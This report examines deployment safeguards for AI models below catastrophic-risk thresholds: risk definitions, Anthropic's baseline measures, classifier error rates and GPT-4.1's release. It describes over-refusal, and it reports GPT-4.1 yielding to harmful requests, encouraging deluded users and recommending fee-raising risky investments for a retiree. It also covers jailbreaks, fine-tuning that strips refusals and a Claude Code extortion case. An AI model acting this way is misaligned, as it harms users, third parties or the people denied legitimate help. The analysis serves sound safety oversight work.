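# Deployment safeguards for AI models that pose little catastrophic risk

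## What counts as catastrophic risk, and what remains below it

AI companies and lawmakers use "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk that an AI model will contribute to harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Since 2023, leading developers have published policies that tie their strictest safeguards to this risk. They test new models for the abilities that such a disaster would require, and add these safeguards if a model has them. A model counts as low-catastrophic-risk if its developer judges that its abilities fall below the levels that trigger these safeguards.

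A model that poses little catastrophic risk can still give a sick person dangerous advice, write a scammer's letters, expose private records or rank job applicants unfairly. Companies that offer such a model to the public therefore need a deployment regime, meaning the rules, tests, controls and reporting channels that apply once people use it. How much the regime has to cover depends on which harms count as catastrophic.

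### Where the line runs

Anthropic (2023) gave figures for catastrophic risk in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 gave a figure for economic damage but none for deaths. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), added a figure for deaths. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted on 29 September 2025, defines catastrophic risk in its own way; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the text. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes how the company meets its legal duties, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the July 2026 version of the policy that began in 2023.

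| Document | Deaths or injuries | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The model causes the damage directly, and it would not have occurred otherwise |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None; the term includes existential risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The term is "severe harm" |
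| SB 53, 2025 (AGORA) | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident, by one of three routes |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property | A single incident |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number | No number | Plain meaning, such as existential threats |

California's threshold is by far the lowest. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion in property would count under SB 53 but fall far short of the figures in the companies' own policies. The legislature could also have set a different threshold. In July 2025, a State Assembly committee was still working with a draft that read "more than 100 people", and the committee's September analysis gave the final figure of 50.

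These numbers are low, but the law still excludes nearly everything that goes wrong with an ordinary chatbot. The harm must arise from one incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Providing information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

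OpenAI now uses two definitions of catastrophic risk, one for the law and one for its own purposes, and acknowledges that they may differ. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents. A model can therefore fall below a company's own threshold but above California's. OpenAI's own threshold may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

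### How a developer rates a model

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI first chooses which abilities to track. An ability qualifies if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm. That harm must also be at least as large as the table specifies, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI found that three areas met these conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. For each area, it describes a High threshold and a Critical threshold for more dangerous abilities. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

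Testers then try to get the most out of the model by using a version that rarely refuses, the strongest settings and the best supporting software, since a determined attacker would do the same. They begin with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. Company leadership makes the final decision. For a model below High, the group may recommend no further action. The framework no longer distinguishes among models below High. OpenAI used to grade them "low" or "medium" but dropped those grades in 2025, on the ground that they had played no part in its operations.

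In 2023, Anthropic started by asking how much a model adds to what a person can already get from search engines and textbooks. It placed Claude 2 below the threshold for catastrophic risk because the model's help with dangerous subjects was either available elsewhere or too unreliable to matter. Until October 2024 the company relied on tests specified in advance, but since then it has required a positive case that a model is far enough from each threshold.

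Applying risk thresholds takes considerable judgement. OpenAI errs on the side of caution by treating any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says that it has sometimes rated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. But developers also interpret their own rules, and their interpretations can be disputed, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model rated High in cybersecurity. Outside experts claimed that the rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model acting on its own against its makers' intentions. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) recounts OpenAI's reply that the duty arises only when a model can also operate independently for long periods. The framework's wording partly supports each side, because the condition about long-range autonomy appears in the description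 of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards beside it.

The rating depends on what a model can do when used by an attacker or acting on its own, and very little on the product a company builds with it. A coding assistant for engineers and a companion for lonely teenagers would share a rating if they ran on the same model. The companion's personality, its memory of past conversations, the age of its users and the hours they spend with it do not affect whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI does reassess a model when the conditions of deployment change a great deal, such as when it lets customers retrain the model, but the reassessment is still about severe harm.

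OpenAI made this boundary explicit in 2025 when it removed persuasion from the framework because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Outside the framework, it continued to study how its models affect users' emotional well-being. The 2026 legal framework does include "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI uses the term for influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, which are a different problem from a chatbot that gradually isolates one user from her family.

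### Models above and below the line in late 2026

Flagship models no longer count as posing little catastrophic risk. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Anthropic's models are harder to classify because the company no longer uses its AI Safety Levels to set requirements for future models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a chain of eight claims for why its most capable models, including Mythos 5, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Several of those claims concern the models' training and the monitoring around them, whereas a single claim would be enough if the models were simply too weak to be dangerous.

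Older models are the clearest group below the threshold for catastrophic risk. In April 2025, when GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were already on the market, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Small models are often below the threshold too. Developers make many of them by distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one, and OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model distilled from one below High. That exemption would not cover a small model distilled from Astra.

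Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, need more careful assessment. OpenAI's framework provides for tests on retrained versions when a developer plans to release the weights, since users could do the retraining themselves. Openness alone does not determine a model's rating, and an open-weight model with modest capabilities remains below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

Companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or a romantic partner, often have no published risk rating. SB 53 requires safety disclosures only from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (the EU AI Act also sorts models by computing power), and a small app company may not have trained such a model. The judgment that its model poses little catastrophic risk then rests on the model's size and age. That judgment is usually reliable, though the legislature added a finding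 to SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

### The risks that remain

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that models at its second safety level, ASL-2, still carried "trust and safety, legal, and ethical risks", catastrophic risk aside. It also listed baseline safeguards for these models. Anthropic did not define the three kinds of risk, but each has a fairly settled meaning.

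Trust and safety is the online industry's name for preventing, detecting and acting on harmful use and output, such as a swindler using a chatbot to write a thousand convincing letters to pensioners. Legal risk arises where a model's output breaks a law or exposes a company to a claim, as when a clinic's assistant shows one patient another patient's records. An ethical risk can exist even where no law applies. For example, a tool for marking school essays might give lower marks to pupils who write in a regional dialect. One event can fall under all three headings.

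Who gets hurt also matters. A user who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine had at least some chance to doubt the answer, stop using the product or report it. A pensioner who receives a scam letter written with a chatbot never used the product or accepted its terms, and may never learn that a model was involved. Controls that depend on users' complaints will tend to miss such cases. Sometimes the user is the one doing the harm, and then serving the user well makes things worse for other people.

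Responsibility is split as well. The developer makes the model. The deployer puts it to use in a product or a decision, and the user is the person who works with the result. If a bank licenses a model to assess loan applications, the bank is the deployer, its loan officer is the user, and the applicant is neither. One company can hold two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it offers its own models through ChatGPT. (SB 53 uses the verb "deploy" more narrowly, for the developer's act of making a model available to others.)

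The developer can retrain the model, while the deployer knows who the customers are and what depends on each answer. Developers address this division partly through usage policies, which set rules for what customers and users may do with a model. The Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic's update for November 2026 requires high-risk health, legal and financial uses to have a human with authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. The hospital or bank has to find that person and give them enough time to review the recommendations properly.

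### One large event and many small ones

Thresholds for catastrophe are mostly based on the size of a single event. But the total harm from a widely used product is the number of conversations multiplied by the chance that one goes wrong and by the damage when it does.

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. Suppose a chatbot has 200 million users who each hold five conversations a week, for a total of one billion conversations a week, or 52 billion a year. If one conversation in ten million contributes to a serious injury, there are 100 such injuries a week, or 5,200 a year. If one conversation in a thousand costs somebody $40 through a mistake about a bill or a refund, the yearly loss is about $2.1 billion.

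Both totals exceed the thresholds in California's SB 53, but the law would not count them because no single incident injures more than one person or costs more than $40. OpenAI's 2025 definition has no single-incident condition, and 5,200 grave injuries would meet its threshold. But OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and a company can correct a chatbot that gives bad advice.

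There is a good reason for that condition. Nobody can undo an epidemic, but a developer that learns of the first ten injuries can retrain the model before the next thousand. OpenAI also says its high bar is meant to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their magnitude. But the developer can retrain in time only if somebody notices the first ten injuries, and each one reaches a different hospital or lawyer and looks like an isolated misfortune.

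Testing before release will not help much with failures this rare. In the invented example, a developer that examined 10,000 typical conversations would expect to find 0.001 injuries. It would have to examine about seven million for an even chance of finding at least one, and the public would have that many conversations in a little over an hour.

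## Anthropic's baseline safeguards, 2023 to 2026

Tests before release miss rare failures, so a developer also needs safeguards that keep working after release. Anthropic listed five such safeguards in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023: model cards, an acceptable use policy, channels for reporting harmful output, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and trust and safety tooling, meaning software that detects harmful use so that the company can act on it. Along with some security measures, these made up the ASL-2 standard, the company's baseline for models that need no extra protection against catastrophe.

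Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, fell under this standard, and the company thought other leading models of 2023 belonged at the same level. Each higher level kept the measures of the levels below it, so the baseline would also apply to more dangerous models later. Anthropic said the policy did not change its current products beyond safety practices it already followed. The five measures also overlapped substantially with the voluntary commitments several companies had made to the White House in July 2023.

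### Model cards

A model card, which Anthropic now calls a system card, is a report that the developer publishes with a new model. The ASL-2 standard required it to cover the model's capabilities and limitations, the tests the developer ran and the uses the developer intended. The card helps keep people from using a model for work it does badly, and its most important readers are deployers. For example, a clinic that wants a model to draft letters to patients cannot run thousands of tests of its own, but it can check the card to see whether the developer tested medical answers, and in which languages.

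The promise applied to "significant new models" without defining "significant", and it set no deadline or minimum set of tests. Anthropic could have kept it by publishing a card that contained nothing about medicine or hiring. The clinic's patients will almost certainly never read the card. It also describes only the model, while the patients interact with a product that combines the model with the clinic's instructions and records.

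Anthropic has continued to publish these reports. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026. In the card, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, but called this assessment uncertain. This candour is useful, but it concerned catastrophic risk, and the clinic would need an equally frank account of how often the model gets a dose wrong.

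### The usage policy

The second measure required Anthropic to maintain and enforce rules on how people may use its models. At a minimum, the rules had to restrict uses that could cause a catastrophe or "direct and severe harm to individuals".

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including businesses that reach Claude through a cloud provider and those businesses' customers. Some of its prohibitions apply to everyone. It sets further requirements for uses with a higher risk of harming individuals, and separate guidelines for consumer chatbots, products for minors, and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

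The high-risk requirements most benefit people who never use the product themselves. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the human review required for health, legal and financial decisions extends to livelihoods and essential services, and a business must tell the people affected that it used AI. A loan applicant who knows that a model assessed her application can at least ask for an explanation. When Claude operates a potentially dangerous machine on its own, someone must be able to monitor and stop the machine, which must remain safe if Claude disconnects.

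Rules like these are hard to enforce because Anthropic can see what a bank sends to Claude and what Claude sends back, but not whether the loan officer reads the recommendations or approves 200 of them in an hour. The policy works best against misuse that is visible in the conversation.

Anthropic can also change its rules on its own whenever it likes. Business Today reports that the November 2026 version dropped a blanket ban on personalised voter and campaign targeting, so a campaign may now prepare voter information in several languages. The rules still forbid deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data. The change looks reasonable, because the old ban covered harmless work as well as harmful work. Anthropic announced the change on 8 October, giving customers five weeks' notice.

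### Reporting channels

In 2023, users of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, could report a harmful answer from within the product. Businesses that used the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, could report one by emailing a dedicated address. The ASL-2 standard required Anthropic to keep such channels and mark them clearly.

Reports matter most for harm that nobody has thought to look for. If a chatbot gives a polite, fluent but wrong answer about mixing two medicines, filters for harmful content probably won't flag it, and the person who falls ill may be the first to know that anything went wrong.

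But many victims will not report anything, including some who used the product. A user may be pleased with a conversation in which a chatbot flattered them into a bad decision. A patient who talks to a clinic's assistant may not know that it runs on Claude, and so may complain to the clinic instead. The commitment did not require the clinic to pass complaints on, or require Anthropic to answer reports within a certain time or publish how many it received.

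A later version of the standard added a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of wording or presenting a request so that a model answers something it would otherwise refuse, and a universal one works across many subjects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists recent bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026 and targeted the filters for biological weapons. Hundreds of people have taken part in the programme. Anthropic has since built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and considers that it has met its goal of matching or exceeding what these participants find together. These measures protect well against skilled attackers but don't help a user who discovers that the model gives bad advice about debt.

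### Refusal training and Constitutional AI

Refusal training is meant to stop a model from helping people do harm, such as a swindler who asks for a convincing fake letter from a bank. The ASL-2 standard gave Constitutional AI as an example of a suitable method and allowed "other improved techniques". Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The constitution is a written set of principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, and the model largely applies them to itself.

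The first stage produces examples of good answers:

1. Researchers take a model that they have trained only to be helpful and give it a request that invites harm. It usually complies.
2. They ask the model to criticise its own answer in the light of one principle, picked at random.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer to fix the fault, and repeat the criticism and rewriting with other principles.
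4. They train a model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage teaches the model to prefer such answers:

1. The newly trained model writes two answers to each request.
2. Another model reads a principle and chooses the answer that fits it better.
3. The researchers use these choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, to train a scoring model.
4. They adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, so that its answers earn higher scores.

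Developers had previously paid large numbers of people to read pairs of answers and mark the less harmful one. Constitutional AI replaces that part of the human work and sets out the standards in a text that anyone can read and dispute. In the original experiments, people judged the constitutional model less harmful than a conventionally trained model of similar helpfulness. It also tended to explain its objections, whereas the conventional model evaded the question. When the researchers trained the constitutional model for too long, however, its answers became harsh or were padded with stock reassurances.

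The method depends on the judgement of the model that applies the principles. If that model does not recognise a certain kind of fraud, it will not criticise answers that assist that fraud, and the chatbot will not learn to refuse such requests. Even a perfect judge would have trouble with requests whose purpose is hidden. A thief and a bank's security trainer may ask for the same fake email. A thief can also divide the job into parts, each harmless on its own.

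Refusal training does even less to prevent harm that begins with a legitimate request, such as an employer asking a model to rank job applicants or a patient asking about a medicine. The model should help with these requests, and other kinds of training and testing have to ensure that the ranking is fair and the answer is correct.

### When a model refuses too much

A parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets may ask a chatbot how many would be dangerous. Someone planning a poisoning might ask a similar question, so a cautious model may refuse to answer. This error, called over-refusal, can lead to injury. More often, it wastes the time of nurses, novelists and security engineers, whose work involves alarming words.

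Training a model to answer fewer harmful requests tends to make it refuse more harmless ones, and vice versa. For example, a model trained on many refusals involving poisons learns to associate refusal with the topic of poisons as well as with intent to poison someone. Developers therefore have to measure both kinds of error, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests.

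Anthropic's system cards of 2025 and 2026 report results from two tests. One measures how often the model responds harmlessly to requests that violate the company's usage policy, and the other measures how often it refuses legitimate requests on the same sensitive subjects. A new model is an improvement only if it does better on one test without doing worse on the other, or if the gain clearly outweighs the loss.

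A perfect score on these tests does not rule out unsafe responses. If a model responds safely to all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. People who want to misuse a model also try requests unlike those in the test, rewording them until one works.

The developer also decides which answers count as correct. The usage policy before November 2026 banned writing personalised messages to voters, so refusing to write them was correct, but under the new policy the same refusal may count as an over-refusal. Two companies with different policies could therefore publish identical scores for models that behave quite differently.

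### From a classifier's score to a ban

Trust and safety tooling operates outside the model, unlike refusal training. Its main component is a safety classifier, a separate model that scores prompts or answers for harmful content. In 2023, Anthropic ran a safety classifier on claude.ai, on its API and through the partners that distributed its models. The company reserved the right to switch it off in a very small number of extremely low-risk cases involving its own staff.

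A user might ask for 50 versions of a letter in which a bank requests a customer's PIN. The classifier scores the prompt at, say, 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the company has set the cut-off at 0.8, the system blocks the request. A more discreet prompt might have scored 0.4 and gone through to the model. A second classifier can then score the answer as the model writes it. Plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 describe a classifier that updates its score with every token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, so the system doesn't have to wait for the whole answer.

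Slower checks can run after the conversation. The same plans included a small, cheap model that would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a larger model for detailed analysis. Human reviewers would handle cases that needed judgement. Anthropic intended this design for more dangerous models and did not present it as binding, but it suits any product with more conversations than people can read.

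Under the current policy, Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them, or terminate their access if it suspects that they may have broken the rules. In rare cases it goes further. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, which relies on reporting by The Verge, describes a case from September 2026 in which the company passed a Florida woman's messages to the police.

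Scoring conversations one at a time misses harm that is spread over many of them. For example, a single invented news story looks like fiction, and a single social media profile looks like marketing. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so the company has now put them in one place. Clearer rules help honest customers and make bans easier to justify, but finding such a network still requires someone to connect the accounts.

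Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to help steal personal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the organisations paid, and some of the demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a new classifier for this type of activity, but only after the criminal had found victims. A demand of that size is serious for a hospital, but seventeen ransoms of $500,000 would total $8.5 million, about a hundredth of the property damage that California's law treats as catastrophic.

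### Why most alarms are false

A calculation with assumed figures shows why companies cannot just ban every account that a classifier flags. Suppose people hold 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

It flags 95 of the 100 harmful conversations, but also 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flagged conversations are harmful, or about 1.9%.

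Most flags are wrong because harm is rare. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 10,000 of the million conversations were harmful, the same classifier would raise 9,500 correct flags and about 4,950 false ones, so about two in three flags would be correct. A company could therefore act with some confidence on flags for a common abuse like spam, but would have very little reason to trust a flag for a rare one like a planned attack.

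One remedy is a stricter cut-off. Suppose it reduces false flags to 0.05% of harmless conversations but catches only 70% of harmful ones. The classifier then raises 70 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so about 12% of its flags are correct, but it misses 30 harmful conversations instead of five.

A second review stage usually makes a better bargain. Suppose a larger model rereads the 5,095 flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones:

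| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| After the second stage | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

Human reviewers now have to read about 186 conversations instead of 5,095, which takes less than 16 hours instead of 425 at five minutes each. However, the second model wrongly clears nine or ten harmful conversations that the first classifier had flagged.

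The assumed 2% may be too low, because the conversations that the first classifier gets wrong are confusing ones. The larger model may also flag a nurse's question about overdoses. If the second stage wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms, about 1,000 of them would remain, and only 8% of the flags would be correct. A different kind of evidence, such as the account's history, helps more than classifying the same text again.

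The sanction should depend on how far a case has progressed through these stages. Blocking one answer based on the first score would only slightly annoy a harmless user. Closing every flagged account at that point would shut out about 5,000 innocent people to stop 95 others, and reporting every flagged user to the police would be far worse.

To judge such a system, outsiders would need to know what share of its flags are correct and what share of harmful conversations it catches. The ASL-2 standard did not require Anthropic to publish either figure. The company publishes counts of banned accounts and appeals, but these are a poor substitute. Bans may rise because of more misuse, better detection or more mistakes. Successful appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contested, and neither count includes undetected misuse.

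### Filters for fine-tuning

Some businesses want to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples so that it learns their style or subject. Fine-tuning can also undo refusal training. A customer could supply a few hundred examples in which the model helps with fraud, and the model would learn to do the same for anyone who asked.

The ASL-2 standard required two checks wherever Anthropic offered automated fine-tuning. Before training, a filter had to search the customer's data for harmful examples. After training, an automated evaluation had to test whether the model still behaved harmlessly, for instance by comparing its refusals of harmful requests with the original model's.

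The second check is necessary because training on clean data can also do damage. A furniture shop's training examples might consist entirely of conversations in which the assistant does what the customer asks. These would pass a filter, but a model trained only on them may become more compliant in general, including towards the swindler with his bank letters. The evaluation can catch this, provided its test requests resemble those the finished product will receive.

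Both checks depend on the developer's control of the training, so they would not protect anyone from a retrained open-weight model.

### What became of the list

By May 2025, when version 2.2 of the policy took effect, Anthropic had moved the ASL-2 standard to an appendix. The appendix kept all five measures but grouped them slightly differently. Model cards and the usage policy shared an entry, as did refusal training and automated detection. Fine-tuning had its own entry, and the bug bounty was now listed with the reporting channels. These changes probably predate version 2.2, because the changelog for that version lists only a small amendment to the security rules for more dangerous models.

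The same appendix described the security half of the baseline. Anthropic was to maintain a system that could "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", with checks on suppliers, visitor logs at its offices, staff training, separation between internal systems and rapid response to incidents. In October 2024, the company had removed promises to protect against large-scale attacks and against outsiders who copy a model by distillation, reasoning that models at this level had not yet reached dangerous capabilities. That reasoning holds up for catastrophic risk, but someone who copies such a model's abilities without its refusals could still use the copy for fraud.

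In version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, Anthropic replaced the ASL-2 appendix with a note on how it now used the term AI Safety Level. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still appears to be current. In it, Anthropic explains that a specific list of controls for future levels of capability had proved "overly rigid". The company prefers to decide what kind of argument a developer should be able to make for the safety of its systems.

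This is a fair reason for leaving ASL-4 open, since nobody knows yet what protection such a model would need, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped the baseline. A reporting button and a filter for training data were familiar measures in 2023 and were no less suitable for ordinary models in 2026. The better explanation is that Anthropic wants the policy to concentrate on its most central measures against catastrophe. For other concerns, it refers readers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

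But the Usage Policy is a different sort of document. It consists mainly of duties for users, whereas the ASL-2 list consisted of duties for Anthropic. The measures have fared differently as a result:

| Measure in the ASL-2 standard | Written position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model cards | Anthropic mentions system cards in version 3.4 but does not promise them. It promises regular Risk Reports, which cover catastrophic risk. |
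| Usage policy | The policy is in force, and Anthropic states in it that its Safeguards Team enforces the rules. |
| Reporting channels | Version 3.4 contains no promise of a channel for ordinary users. It includes bug bounties among the protections against chemical and biological weapons. |
| Refusal training | Version 3.4 contains no general promise to train models to refuse. |
| Trust and safety tooling | Anthropic describes detection, monitoring and real-time blocks in the Usage Policy. In version 3.4 it promises classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. |
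| Fine-tuning filters | Version 3.4 contains no promise to filter data or to test fine-tuned models. |

The promises about weapons apply only to models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make such weapons. So for a model that poses little catastrophic risk, the Usage Policy is the only one of the five measures that Anthropic still plainly sets out in either of these two documents, along with a short description of the tools that enforce it. This does not account for Anthropic's older commitments to the White House.

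The nearest equivalent for refusal training is a plan to log Anthropic's AI development and check the logs for training that departs from the company's public constitution, the successor to the principles of 2022. Anthropic attached this plan to its threshold for automated AI research. As Zinner reports, the company announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The plan is meant to detect sabotage and security threats, though it may well improve ordinary models too.

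This mostly does not mean that Anthropic has stopped the work. It still publishes system cards, blocks harmful answers and closes accounts, but the checks that would reveal a lapse have changed. The Responsible Scaling Policy has a procedure for staff to report breaches, a roughly annual outside review and a public log of amendments, which the board must approve. While the baseline was part of the policy, a failure to filter fine-tuning data would have been a breach that an employee could report. It would now be a breach only if the company had described the filter in a Risk Report, where it promises to follow its descriptions or disclose noteworthy changes.

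It is unclear how much these procedures helped the baseline safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its rules, including finishing a round of tests three days late. All four concerned tests for catastrophic capabilities. The company may have kept all its ASL-2 deployment commitments, but any breaches would have been harder to spot than a missed testing deadline, because few of the baseline's requirements were as precise as a three-month interval.

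From the beginning, the five deployment measures also left out how a product stores or shares conversations, which can expose what users say even when the model behaves well. In July 2026, according to Protos, Anthropic and the major search engines had to remove shared Claude links from search results because the links had exposed customers' conversations and reportedly some private credentials.

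## GPT-4.1: a model released without a system card

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models that businesses could build into their own products through its API. The company had published safety findings with GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, but not with GPT-4.1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, who said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get its own system card. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time.

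A bank that switched to GPT-4.1 in April 2025 had nothing comparable to the system card OpenAI published for GPT-4.5 that February. In that card, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe output on 99% of ordinary harmful requests but on only 85% of a harder set, and that it complied with only 71% of the harmless requests in the standard test. The card also included GPT-4o's figures (98%, 83% and 71%), so a bank could compare the two models before switching.

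### The argument over "frontier"

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected mainly to how the company had backed away from its commitment to test fine-tuned models. In a post quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing, and thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report a broader complaint from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. She thought OpenAI and other companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models.

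OpenAI answered CyberScoop by pointing to its Preparedness Framework, which it had updated the day after the release, and to a 2023 post on AI governance, which limited its commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". OpenAI had a fairly good case based on the wording. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing results for "major deployments" and covers "every frontier model", but it defines neither term and leaves doubtful cases to OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group. The 2023 wording is even narrower, because if the frontier moves with the market, a company whose models always came second would never have to report anything.

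OpenAI was probably also right that GPT-4.1 posed little catastrophic risk. Soon afterwards, its advisory group found that two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini, stayed below the High threshold in all three areas the company tracks. Yet OpenAI published a system card for those two. All three models were apparently below the threshold, and OpenAI decided which ones got a system card based on whether it considered them frontier models.

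A model's rank has little to do with how many people use it. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. That gave programmers good reason to switch. OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT in May, and *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports the company's defence that it introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with the model. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini replaced its predecessor for all ChatGPT users, including free users.

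### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, a month after the API release, OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub*, a web page of test results for its models. The hub's four groups of tests measure whether a model complies with requests for banned content, whether it withstands jailbreaks, how often it gets facts wrong, and whether it puts the developer's instructions above a user's when the two conflict.

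OpenAI's hub for safety test results covered GPT-4.1, so customers could finally compare it with other models. OpenAI presented the hub as a supplement to system cards, which record results only at launch, and promised to update it. *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that the new results would come with "major model updates", which again leaves OpenAI to decide what is major. OpenAI also chose which results to include, and Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes the company describing them as "a subset".

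A good system card is more useful than a page of scores because it also covers intended uses and limitations. Some of the standard tests had also become too easy. GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 all scored 98% or 99% on ordinary harmful requests, and only the harder set of requests showed a clear difference between them.

### What outsiders found in GPT-4.1

SplxAI, a company that sells safety testing, examined GPT-4.1 within weeks of its release. Its researchers set up a financial adviser chatbot with GPT-4o and with GPT-4.1, giving both the same 11 written security instructions against failures such as leaking data or producing harmful content. CyberScoop reports that in more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

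The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because the researchers had written the instructions for GPT-4o. They got better results after spending four to five hours writing new instructions from scratch, following OpenAI's advice for the new model. Adding the recommended wording to the old instructions did not help, and in some cases it raised the error rate. But many businesses would have kept their old instructions, so their customers would have experienced something close to the original results. The ratio alone does not show how serious the problem was, since a rise from 1% to 3% would matter much less than one from 10% to 30%.

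Anthropic tested GPT-4.1 in June and early July 2025, as part of an agreement with OpenAI to evaluate each other's models. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), a version of Claude played the user in simulated scenarios. Another Claude model scored the conversations, and the scores were averaged over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers expected, usually after a simple direct request. GPT-4.1 was also one of the two models most prone to encouraging users who appeared to have delusions, pushing back at first but giving way after a few turns.

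In one conversation, a simulated financial adviser asked GPT-4.1 how to allocate the money of a 68-year-old retired widow who worried about volatile investments. The model proposed 55% in equities, including crypto and funds that triple market movements, and calculated that annual fee revenue would rise from about 0.97% to between 2.6% and 3.2%. The adviser would have had no reason to report this answer, and a real client would never have seen the conversation.

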